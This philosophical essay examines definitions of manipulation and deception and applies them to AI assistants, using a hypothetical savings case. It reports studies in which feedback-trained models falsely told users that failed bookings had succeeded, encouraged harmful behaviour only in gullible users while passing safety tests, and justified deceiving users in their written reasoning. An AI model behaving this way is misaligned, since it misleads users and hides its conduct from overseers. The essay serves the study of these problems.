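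The definition covers more cases if influence counts as manipulation whenever the person didn't consciously deliberate. Klenk grants that it then handles many standard cases, such as a message written with generative AI that guilt-trips someone into giving to charity. But it also covers testimony, where we accept something on the word of someone who seemed credible. We learn much of what we know this way, and nobody thinks a colleague manipulates us by telling us when a meeting starts. Cohen adds another counterexample, a friendly pat on the shoulder that encourages a colleague at a difficult moment.

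One could reply that fitting emotions are part of good reasoning, and only unfitting ones bypass it. That seems right, but we then need a way to tell which emotional appeals are fitting, and the definition was supposed to provide one.

The bypassing definition also misses cases. Klenk, drawing on the philosophers Marcia Baron and Robert Noggle, observes that charm and peer pressure don't seem to bypass anything. A teenager who smokes because his friends would otherwise drop him may have accurately judged what would happen if he refused.

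In an example from Moti Gorin, which Cohen retells, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James did not bypass or impair Jacques's reasoning, yet he seems to have manipulated him.

Gorin concludes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On his definition, someone who offers good reasons can still be manipulating if those reasons aren't what move him. This gives the right answer about James, but it relies on James's motive rather than on how the person he influences processes the influence.

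### Nudges that give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy challenges the distinction between rational and non-rational routes that the bypassing definition depends on. He argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, and that the quick, automatic processes that respond to them are suited to reasons of that kind. For example, a new employee may keep her employer's default pension plan without consciously weighing it against the others. But the employer's choice of default can serve as a recommendation, and following a recommendation from someone who probably knows more about pensions is reasonable.

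Other work supports part of this. Klenk cites research on the recognition heuristic, the habit of favouring whatever one has heard of, which is rational when well-known things tend to be better in the relevant respect. Cohen defends a customer who takes the salad in front of him, since with a short lunch break he has better uses for his time than comparing every dish.

If Levy is right, asking whether an influence worked through reasoning won't distinguish manipulation from persuasion. We also have to ask whether the cue was good evidence. An employer who chose the default because it suits most of the staff has given the new employee a good reason to accept it. If he chose it because the provider paid him a commission, the same default misleads her, even though her processing could be identical in both cases.

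The argument doesn't excuse every nudge. A surgeon's decision to quote the survival rate may give the patient some information about what the surgeon recommends. If a computer picked the wording at random, it gives the patient no such information, but it may still affect his decision. Saying that the surgeon had to mention one figure first doesn't help either. The encyclopedia compares this defence to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

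### Trickery and mistakes

Noggle's early definition deals better with emotion. It treats manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on less important things. In the standard example, Iago tricks Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational jealousy. On this account, frightening a smoker about lung cancer isn't manipulative if his fear ends up matching the danger.

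The account can also explain how a true statement manipulates. Cohen describes research on people asking to go ahead of someone at a photocopier. They succeed more often if they add that they are in a rush, but adding "because I have to make some copies" works just as well. Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so the person who gives way has mistakenly treated an empty phrase as a reason, even though she believes nothing false about the copies.

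Cohen classifies Noggle's view as outcome-based because, on that view, manipulation depends on the state the person ends up in. A faulty belief, like bypassed reasoning, could be classified as either an outcome or a mechanism. The classification matters when a manipulative-looking method produces the right state of mind. Noggle says it doesn't seem manipulative to make someone feel guilty about something clearly immoral. Cohen agrees that it usually isn't, but thinks rubbing in deserved guilt can be manipulative.

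Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standard determines whether a reason is bad. Some say the influencer must believe the reason he offers is bad, while others say it must actually be bad. A human con artist's reasons usually meet both standards, but the first may not apply to a language model, since it may have no view of its own.

The account has most difficulty with people who give in without making any mistake. In one of Cohen's examples, a couple are discussing a camping trip when the parent who wants to go calls out to the children, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. He knows exactly what his partner did and is neither deceived nor confused.

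Noggle has since tried to put such cases in the same category. In his Mistake Account, published in 2025, he says that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act akratically, or against their own better judgement. That describes the parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone while still thinking he shouldn't. It doesn't describe the camping trip, because the reluctant parent's partner has changed what he thinks he should do, and he acts on that judgement.

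### Pressure

The camping trip is easier to explain as pressure. On this account, manipulation lies on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. The original example is the intimidated patient who took the drug to please his doctor. Nagging, emotional blackmail and subscriptions that people keep because cancelling is too tiring also fit well.

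Cohen doubts that there is any such scale. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, while a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer much harder to resist than the threat, yet most people would call the threat coercion and the offer, at most, manipulation. Ranking the two by how much pressure they exert would therefore put them in the wrong order.

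Much manipulation also involves no pressure. Someone who lists your options in the order most likely to get the answer he wants doesn't penalise you for choosing a different option. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who write about pressure hold only that it is one form of manipulation.

### Combining the accounts

Trickery and pressure each explain cases that the other misses, so one could define manipulation as either one. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Kenton and co-authors later proposed a definition for language agents that covers bypassing, trickery and pressure. They preferred a wide definition for safety reasons, but acknowledged that theirs might be too wide.

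Klenk thinks such definitions have drawbacks. If a definition based on bypassing alone wrongly counts testimony as manipulation, so does any list that treats bypassing as sufficient. A list also doesn't explain what its members have in common, and they may need different remedies. A disclaimer might address hidden influence, for instance, but it won't make a subscription easier to cancel.

His point about testimony is serious, though tightening that item could repair the list. The need for several remedies seems less of a problem, because a regulator can forbid false deadlines and require a cancel button without a theory that unites them. Klenk himself accepts that lists do better when we judge a definition partly by its usefulness, and mentions hate-speech classifiers as a working example.

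Combining the accounts so that manipulation requires both deception and pressure works less well. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is partly coercion and partly deception, but the camping trip involves no deception, and a simple misdirection need not involve pressure.

### A list of mechanisms for AI

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, published in 2024 by El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, put this debate into a form developers could use. Later evaluations, including the study by Akbulut and colleagues, built on the paper.

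El-Sayed and colleagues call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. The system communicates it in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

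None of the conditions mentions an intention, so the definition can apply to a language model without a theory of the model's mind. A failed attempt can qualify because the definition says "likely", just as it can under Tarsney's "tends to".

They then list six mechanisms and rank them by the risk that using them harms the person's decision-making.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
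| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, fearmongering, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Defaults, anchoring, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to her personality | Lower |

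They say the ranking is inexact and invite others to contest it. Part of it rests on their claim that building rapport always risks deceiving people, because AI systems can't have emotions or bonds. Someone unsure whether AI systems can have them could still accept the ranking, since a system's friendly manner doesn't show that it serves the user's interests.

The paper also uses "mechanism" in two senses. A footnote defines mechanisms as psychological processes that explain mental and behavioural phenomena, but the paper lists a model's "functionalities and attributes". Trust happens in the user, but most of the examples are techniques the system uses, such as personalisation.

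The paper distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Sound reasons can lead to outcome harm without process harm. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder. On this view, manipulation always involves process harm, even if nothing bad follows.

El-Sayed and colleagues aim their mitigations at mechanisms partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. They also think people agree more widely about process harms, that processes are easier to act on because fewer other causes interfere, and that stopping bad processes will prevent many bad outcomes. Companies had mostly concentrated on outcomes. Long conversations with chatbots also give subtle persuasion more time to work.

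The paper therefore proposes that testers try to provoke a model into gaslighting, and that developers train classifiers to recognise it or instruct the model to avoid it. The paper warns, however, that such instructions may be fragile.

These are good reasons for working on processes, but like Akbulut and colleagues' reason for counting cues, they don't establish what manipulation is. The claim that manipulation always harms autonomy also needs more support than the definition provides. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that makes her better at thinking for herself. One could reasonably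 reply that she loses a little autonomy on the day she enrols and gains much more later, but someone would still have to show that the loss occurred.

### What the wording doesn't show

Klenk objects more directly to looking for manipulation in text. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent reminder. Cohen makes the same point with "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!", which could be an honest account of the consequences, an attempt to apply pressure, or a threat. We can't tell which from the words, so we need to know what each person wants and how they understand each other.

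So a list of techniques will produce both false positives and false negatives. A classifier that looks for appeals to guilt will wrongly flag the reminder. It may also pass version 3 of the savings case unless it has access to the losses the assistant left out, because every sentence about the riskier fund is true and polite.

Klenk goes further and says there is probably no inherent connection between the words of a message and its manipulativeness. Even if he is right, a classifier can still use an imperfect correlation between the two. It can also read the whole conversation, which may show that the user never promised anything and so make the assistant's reproach look much worse. But a longer transcript usually can't show why the system produced the sentence, and Klenk thinks we often need to know this. He would define manipulation by the influencer's indifference to whether a method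 reveals reasons to the other person.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice. They describe a fitness coach who gives a client scientific evidence for exercising more while shaming him about his body. A count of techniques would record the shaming, but not whether the client changed his habits because of the shaming or the evidence.

### Whether a definition exists

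After so many counterexamples, Cohen suspects that manipulation cannot be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. He treats it as a cluster concept, whose cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees. He thinks we group these cases together because we see the manipulator as operating a person like a machine. This metaphor fits better the more an influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, avoids transparency, gets into the target's head or departs from what people expect in the situation, but no single set of these features is essential.

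One of Cohen's cases shows how far his account departs from the others. A stranger asks a grumpy man waiting at a crossing whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Susser and colleagues and El-Sayed and colleagues both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Cohen thinks the man lied but didn't manipulate the stranger, because he took no interest in how the stranger's mind worked and only wanted him to go away.

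Cohen also argues that neither process nor outcome can settle the matter alone. His counterexample to relying on process is a speaker who presents a valid proof, expecting the listener to get lost and be too embarrassed to admit it. Cohen calls this an immaculate process that still produces manipulation. But "immaculate" describes only the speaker's technique. The listener's processing went badly wrong when embarrassment stopped him from asking questions, and an account based on processing can cover that failure.

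We should also be careful with Klenk's conclusion because most of the counterexamples rely on a shared sense of what counts as manipulation. A reader who doesn't think the smell of baking manipulates anyone can keep the hidden-influence account more easily than Klenk supposes. If people's judgements differ on borderline cases, we should expect every neat definition to conflict with someone's judgement, and this could be true even if one definition is the most useful.

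People can often make decisions about manipulation without a complete definition of it. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that makes someone complain of manipulation, then asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. Either approach would let someone forbid the false deadline without deciding what to say about the grumpy man.

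### The savings case under each account

The table assumes that the company intended the false deadline in version 2 and the omissions in version 3. "Bypassing" here means that the saver's conscious deliberation played no real part.

| Account | 1. Accurate facts | 2. False deadline | 3. Good years only | 4. Unintended flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | No: nobody intended it |
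| Bypassing | No | Only if alarm stops her thinking | No | Yes, if the compliments decide it |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | No: nobody attempted it |
| Pressure | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Bypassing, trickery or pressure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, through bypassing |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is likely to degrade her decision |

The agreement about version 1 depends on the saver using the facts. If she relies on the assistant's confident tone instead, the bypassing account has to count the conversation as manipulative, for the same reason it has trouble with testimony.

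Version 2 is harder to classify than it looks. A saver who believes in the deadline may reason soundly from it: she wants the fund, it closes tonight, so she should act tonight. This is manipulation on the trickery account because her belief is false, but on the bypassing account only if the hurry stops her from thinking. The pressure account could support either verdict, because the assistant invents a cost of waiting but threatens no penalty of its own. El-Sayed and colleagues would say that deception always circumvents rational decision-making, but this is a broader sense of "circumvent" than the one in the bypassing account here.

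In version 3, Noggle can object that the assistant directed her attention away from the losses, even if she reasoned well about the rest. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this cherry-picking.

If the model hallucinated the deadline, version 2 is no longer manipulation under the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, because nobody was trying to mislead her. It still counts as manipulation under the 2024 definition, provided that such messages are likely to degrade people's decisions.

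Version 4 divides the accounts in the same way. The saver doesn't know why the assistant compliments her, and she may now overrate her own judgement, so both Susser and colleagues and Noggle could object to what is happening in her mind. Their definitions exclude the case only because nobody intended it. A human salesman who gave her the same compliments to close the sale would be manipulating her under both definitions.

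## Defining manipulation by what drives the system

Under definitions of manipulation that require an intention, the assistant in version 4 isn't manipulating the saver, although a salesman who gave her the same compliments would be. Anyone who thinks the assistant is manipulating her must explain the compliments by something other than a mental intention.

### Algorithms without intentions

In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) consider three responses. The first is that machines cannot manipulate, so people who accuse an algorithm of it are wrong. The second is that these people are speaking loosely and really mean whoever built the algorithm. The third, which Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour, is to change the concept so that manipulation no longer requires an intention.

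*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024) summarises their view with a hypothetical case that challenges the loose-talk reading. An Instagram engineer trains an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing American users extreme-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others are horrified but can't look away. Both groups watch and click a great deal. The engineer didn't expect this, so if something manipulated the horrified viewers, it wasn't the engineer.

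Someone who thinks machines cannot manipulate can still call the algorithm a harmful product and its maker negligent. Pepp and colleagues also want companies to take precautions before they release such systems, so the practical disagreement may be small. But if a human editor picked the same videos because these viewers can't look away from them, most of us would call that manipulation. The viewers' complaint seems much the same in both cases.

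Simply deleting intention from the definition doesn't work, though. Suppose manipulation is any influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making. Daniel is three months sober and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face influenced him by bypassing his reasoning, but the stranger didn't manipulate him.

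For Pepp and colleagues, a feature or behaviour therefore counts as manipulation only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and is also there partly because of that tendency. Daniel's reaction does not explain why the stranger looks that way, but the algorithm shows those videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

This condition gives plausible results in the savings case. In version 4, training kept the compliments because they increased sales, so they are manipulative if they work by bypassing the saver's judgement. The deadline in version 2 is manipulative if the model invents deadlines because hurried savers buy more, but not if the model hallucinated it and would have been just as likely to do so while discouraging her from buying. The word "partly" is a problem, however, because a model may compliment savers mostly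 because it learned from polite human writing, and only slightly more often because compliments sell. Read literally, "partly" makes that slight increase enough to meet the condition.

Another approach starts with the person who was influenced. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) argues that the injustices that explain manipulated behaviour need not involve anyone's intention, so technology can manipulate us even if it has no intentions.

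### What training rewards

In a trained system, the explanation this condition requires will often be an incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe a way to look for one, using a diagram with nodes for the system's decision, the relevant things in the world, and the reward that training maximises. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. In version 4, a path runs from the compliments, through the saver's confidence in her own judgement, to the sale. If the developers had instead rewarded accuracy, as rated by an auditor before the saver read anything, the path would run through the auditor's mind and not through hers.

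The diagram is useful only if its nodes are well chosen. It may be hard to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, and a system may not represent the world in those terms. The length of time over which the system optimises also matters. A recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps may be able to.

An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulative behaviour. It is not sufficient because a system may never find the behaviour that its training would reward. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. A model with random, untrained settings could produce a manipulative message by chance, though this is very unlikely. More realistically, a model can learn guilt trips by imitating human writing, since its training rewards it for predicting the words whether or not anyone feels guilty.

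Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Developers can also counter these incentives, for example by penalising influence on users or by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of the user's state of mind.

### Manipulation learned from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how such an incentive can turn into behaviour. They had a small, safety-trained language model talk to simulated users played by other language models. After each round, they trained it towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, without telling it to mislead anyone.

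In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views.

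The most worrying result comes from conversations modelled on therapy. In one version, only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. Their background notes contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in these users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

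Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in safety data barely improved the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

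These experiments show that the incentive can produce manipulation, but not how often it does in commercial products. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They admit that the setting about harmful choices is unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the results and could then rate the model more highly. But in the therapy conversations, only a few users had to be exploitable for manipulation to appear, and a few real users could quite plausibly reward a chatbot for encouraging them.

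A list of techniques would not show why the model in the booking setting learned both the false confirmation and the remark about the weather. The two messages have little in common, but both avoided a bad rating, and when filtering removed one, the other replaced it.

### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's indifference view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. A fraudster who poses as a child in distress to get money from a parent may have no special wish to deceive. He wants the money and would use another method if it worked better. On the trickery account, this is manipulation because he intends to mislead the parent, while on the indifference view it is manipulation because he doesn't care whether his method shows the parent any good reason to pay.

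For Klenk, the aim can be a system's function rather than a person's intention, as when a "watch next" button is there to keep people on a site. His view also covers a shop owner who uses automated A/B testing, in which software tries several page designs and installs whichever sells most. The winner may be a deceptive design that the owner never thought about. She didn't intend to trick her customers, so the trickery account doesn't apply to her, but Klenk's does because she was indifferent to how the page got its results.

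We could try to detect indifference by comparing what a system told this user with what it would have told her if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A system with that aim would have mentioned the losses in version 3, and would probably have left out most of the compliments in version 4. Klenk suggests that a difference between the two outputs could indicate manipulation.

But the test and Klenk's definition can give different results. Suppose the assistant in version 1 also learned from sales, and accurate facts happened to be the best way to get this saver to buy. It tells her exactly what an honest adviser would have told her, so it passes the test. Yet it chose those facts because they sell, so by Klenk's definition it manipulated her. Pepp and colleagues need not call this manipulation, because the facts don't bypass her reasoning.

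A defender of the definition could point out that the assistant would have flattered the saver if that had sold better. That is a good reason to distrust it in the next conversation, but a weaker reason to call this one manipulative, since she got accurate facts and used them. The indifference view seems to work better for describing a manipulative system than for testing each message.

Klenk sees a risk that his definition would classify generative AI as manipulative by nature. He compares language models to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who talk without caring whether what they say is true. If predicting the next word never counts as revealing reasons, every answer such a model gives is suspect, even the correct ones. One could reply that the definition also excludes accidental influence, so a model with no goal of influencing anyone isn't manipulative. That reply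 would work for a model trained only to predict text, but not for one trained to increase sales or approval. To classify a model trained partly on accuracy and partly on approval, we would need a much more precise account of what counts as revealing reasons.

### Testing for intention

Incentives and functions explain where a behaviour came from, but a system may have learned to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin, which by default is always at the far right of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it ignored the coin and carried on to the far right, because it had learned to reach the end of the level.

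*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

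The same test applies to the invented deadline. Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. Misleading the saver about the deadline leads to a sale with probability 0.6, and informing her accurately does so with probability 0.4. Now suppose that, because of a rumour, she would believe in the deadline whatever the assistant told her. If informing her about everything else would then also lead to a sale with probability 0.6, the assistant would no longer need to mislead her, so it intended the false belief. The deadline also makes her anxious. If she were going to be anxious anyway, and informing her still led to a sale with probability 0.4, misleading her would remain the better option, so the anxiety was a side effect.

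| What we guarantee | Sales if it misleads | Sales if it informs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| The false belief | 0.6 | 0.6 | Intended |
| The anxiety | 0.6 | 0.4 | Side effect |

The formal definition mostly supports these verdicts, but it is stricter. An outcome passes if informing with that outcome guaranteed yields at least as much expected reward as misleading, so a tie at 0.6 is enough. But the definition also requires guaranteeing as few outcomes as possible, in as few circumstances as possible.

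Suppose there are ten equally likely savers. Four would buy either way, two would buy only if they believed the false deadline, and four would never buy. The assistant sells to six if it misleads them all and to four if it informs them all. To get six sales while informing them all, we need to guarantee the false belief only in the two savers it would persuade. Strictly, then, the assistant intends the false belief in those two cases and not in the other eight. A similar rule gives a sensible result for a video recommender, which doesn't intend the viewing time it gets when someone falls asleep with the app on. The rule seems less natural for lies. If a man sent the same false email to ten people, we would normally say that he meant to deceive all ten.

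The verdict on anxiety needs a further check, because an agent can intend several outcomes together. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these would have been enough on its own, but she intends all three. Suppose sales stay at 0.4 if we guarantee only the saver's anxiety or only that she will decide tonight, but rise to 0.6 if we guarantee both. The system would then intend the anxiety after all. We can rule this out if the anxiety doesn't affect the sale by any route, since Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that lie on a path from its decision to its reward.

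Even a genuine side effect may matter. If an assistant reliably frightens people, its developers should know about it. Lawyers sometimes treat the almost certain side effects of a deliberate act as indirectly intended, but Ward and colleagues leave this kind of intention out of their definition.

All this assumes that we know what the agent is maximising. For real systems, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always adapts optimally and misleads only when that is strictly better. The last condition rules out misleading when the options are tied. With both options at 0.6, an assistant might keep inventing deadlines because it has no reason to stop, and the behavioural version would miss the intention.

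In an informal demonstration with GPT-4, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. The model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user medical help. The same reasoning failed in another informal demonstration, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Read naively, the refusal means that the model had intended to teach the user to make C-4.

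Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the name made it put more weight on avoiding harm. In either case, the extra sentence was supposed only to guarantee an outcome, but it would also have changed how GPT-4 understood the request or weighed its harm. An evaluator who tells a sales assistant "I already know the fund closes at midnight" could run into the same problem, because the remark also signals that the customer is in a hurry.

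Intention also depends on how the agent sees the world. Suppose Louis wants to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend that death. Likewise, an assistant that mistakenly represents the fund as closing at midnight may intend the saver to believe it, but it doesn't intend her to believe something false.

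### How much a deceiver needs

Definitions of AI deception differ in whether they consider what drives the system. Tarsney's requires only that the system's statement tends to mislead. Park and co-authors, in their 2023 survey, require the system to produce false beliefs systematically, in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which excludes a one-off hallucination. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a 2025 survey by Chen and co-authors, draws on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals, and requires the false belief to benefit the deceiver. For a sales assistant, the benefit would presumably be a higher reward rather than a commission.

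Dung's minimal condition for being capable of deception also requires that the behaviour occur because the false beliefs it causes serve the system's goals. But he attributes a goal to a system whenever doing so helps to explain or predict its behaviour, so the goal needn't be a distinct state inside it. He then describes deceptive systems along several dimensions, such as how skilful they are and how much they know about their situation.

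Thormann proposes a more demanding definition in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 draft whose extended abstract carries the name Tom-Felix Berger. He defines *strategic* deception through simplified versions of belief and desire, which together cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true. The same belief-like state must also be able to pair with a different desire-like state, and vice versa, and each new pairing must produce different behaviour.

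These states require neither consciousness nor a mind. Even a thermostat has them in a very limited way, because the same reading of 17 degrees turns the heating on or leaves it off depending on the target temperature. An animal's alarm call may not involve such states if it always triggers the same flight, since the information it carries can't be separated from the instruction to flee.

On this definition, the assistant strategically deceives the saver about the deadline if it meets all of these conditions:

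1. It causes her to believe that the fund closes at midnight, which is false.
2. It has a belief-like state to the effect that the fund doesn't close then.
3. Its message results from a desire-like state that she believe in the deadline, together with a belief-like state that the message will make her believe it.

Thormann gives four arguments for preferring this to a behavioural definition. One is that behavioural definitions do not distinguish deception from error. Suppose a model's training data includes forum posts claiming that there is a seahorse emoji, and the model represents this as true. It tells a user that the emoji exists and backs this up with a link. The model is only passing on its own mistake, but Tarsney's definition counts the statement as deceptive. The statement also meets Dung's condition if the model has the goal of pleasing users and convincing them serves that goal.

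He also argues that researchers use "strategic deception" more narrowly. They usually exclude hallucinations, and some exclude conditioned responses, such as an opossum playing dead. A chatbot that agrees with everyone because disagreement got bad ratings may be showing a conditioned response rather than strategic deception.

The third argument is that a system is more dangerous if it keeps track of what its listener believes and what would convince her, because it can adapt its deception to each listener and situation. Thormann thinks a system that doesn't track these things would be limited to reflexes and less systematic falsehoods, which are easier to guard against.

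Finally, he thinks his definition would help researchers who search for deception inside models, because it specifies what to look for. A skilled deceiver might behave exactly like an honest system during tests, so its behaviour might never reveal the deception.

The best reply is that these definitions serve different purposes. Tarsney wants to protect people from being misled, and a patient who acts on a hallucinated dosage needs that protection whatever the model represents. Thormann agrees that a system that can persuade people to do harmful things is dangerous regardless of its internal workings, but says that his category identifies such systems with fewer false alarms. The hallucinated dosage is a false alarm only if we are looking for scheming systems rather than harmful statements. Thormann also acknowledges that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define strategic deception.

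The argument from danger can also support a behavioural definition. Thormann says that flexible, systematic deception would be strong evidence of the states he describes, because it would be a huge coincidence if a system behaved that way without them. If so, a behavioural definition that required such flexibility would pick out nearly the same systems as one based on those states, and it would exclude the opossum and most hallucinations. A system that hides its abilities during tests would still be a practical problem, and in that case evidence about its internal states would be valuable under any definition.

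The models that Williams and colleagues trained show how hard it is to get that evidence. The booking assistant had received the error message when it told users their booking had succeeded, so it didn't simply lack information. The therapy model behaved differently with gullible users, but the researchers compare this to a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to certain cues. A fixed link between signs of gullibility and encouragement could produce this difference without the model representing what those users would believe.

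Williams and colleagues also let a therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This would be evidence of an intention to manipulate if the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answers, but other studies have found that such reasoning doesn't always do so. In this study, the justifications shifted to fit whatever behaviour training had rewarded, even though the researchers had not trained the model on its written reasoning.

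Thormann proposes looking at the model's internal activity instead. He cites Yang and co-authors, who found that when they prompted models to lie, the internal patterns for true and false statements swapped places in the late stages of processing. Replacing the patterns with those from honest answers made the models answer honestly. Zhu and co-authors found patterns that represent what characters in a story believe. Neither result shows that a model deceives someone because it represents what she will believe. To test that, researchers would have to find such a representation when the model gives its deceptive answer, then disrupt it and see whether the model deceives less effectively. If the booking assistant still confirmed failed bookings as smoothly after the disruption, its false confirmations would be closer to the opossum's reflex than to strategic deception.

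## What behaviourism supports

Someone who classifies influence by its effects can skip that experiment. She can record that users believed in bookings that didn't exist without settling what was going on inside the model. This sounds like behaviourism, the family of views that explain or define the mental through behaviour and its circumstances. But her classification needs only a methodological rule, which is to sort influences by their effects without using facts about the influencer's mind. People can follow this rule without believing that minds are nothing but behaviour, so the fact that behaviourism lost its dominance in psychology and philosophy decades ago is not by itself a reason to reject the classification.

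### Three doctrines and a rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes three doctrines. *Methodological behaviourism*, which the psychologist John Watson championed in the early twentieth century, is the rule that psychologists should study behaviour and leave out mental states, which are private. *Psychological behaviourism* is the theory that stimuli, learning history and reinforcement cause people and animals to behave as they do. *Logical behaviourism*, also called analytical behaviourism, is a theory of what statements about mental states mean. On this theory, "Henry has a toothache" means something like "Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004).

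Effect-only classification doesn't need behaviourism's theory of meaning. A speed camera measures how fast a car is going without recording why the driver is hurrying, but the people who install it don't have to think that drivers have no reasons, or that reasons are patterns of driving. Effect-only classification doesn't need behaviourism's theory of causes either. An evaluator can find that false deadlines lead savers into choices they wouldn't endorse, yet have no view on whether reinforcement explains this.

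Even logical behaviourism wouldn't justify classifying influence by its psychological outcome. On that view, an assistant's intention to mislead is just a set of dispositions. Two assistants might each tell the saver about a midnight deadline and get her to transfer £4,000. If she had asked to see the fund's terms, one would have produced them and admitted its mistake, while the other would have invented a reason why they were unavailable. A logical behaviourist should say that these assistants have different intentions, even though they had the same effect on a saver who never asked. Two assistants can have the same effect in one conversation without having the same dispositions across every conversation that could have taken place.

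A logical behaviourist also has trouble saying that an intention explains a message. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who behaves jealously with little provocation. We would ordinarily say he does so because he feels jealous. But if feeling jealous is just the tendency to behave that way, it can't also cause the tendency. Likewise, if an assistant's wish to close a sale is just its tendency to flatter customers and invent deadlines, the wish can't cause that tendency.

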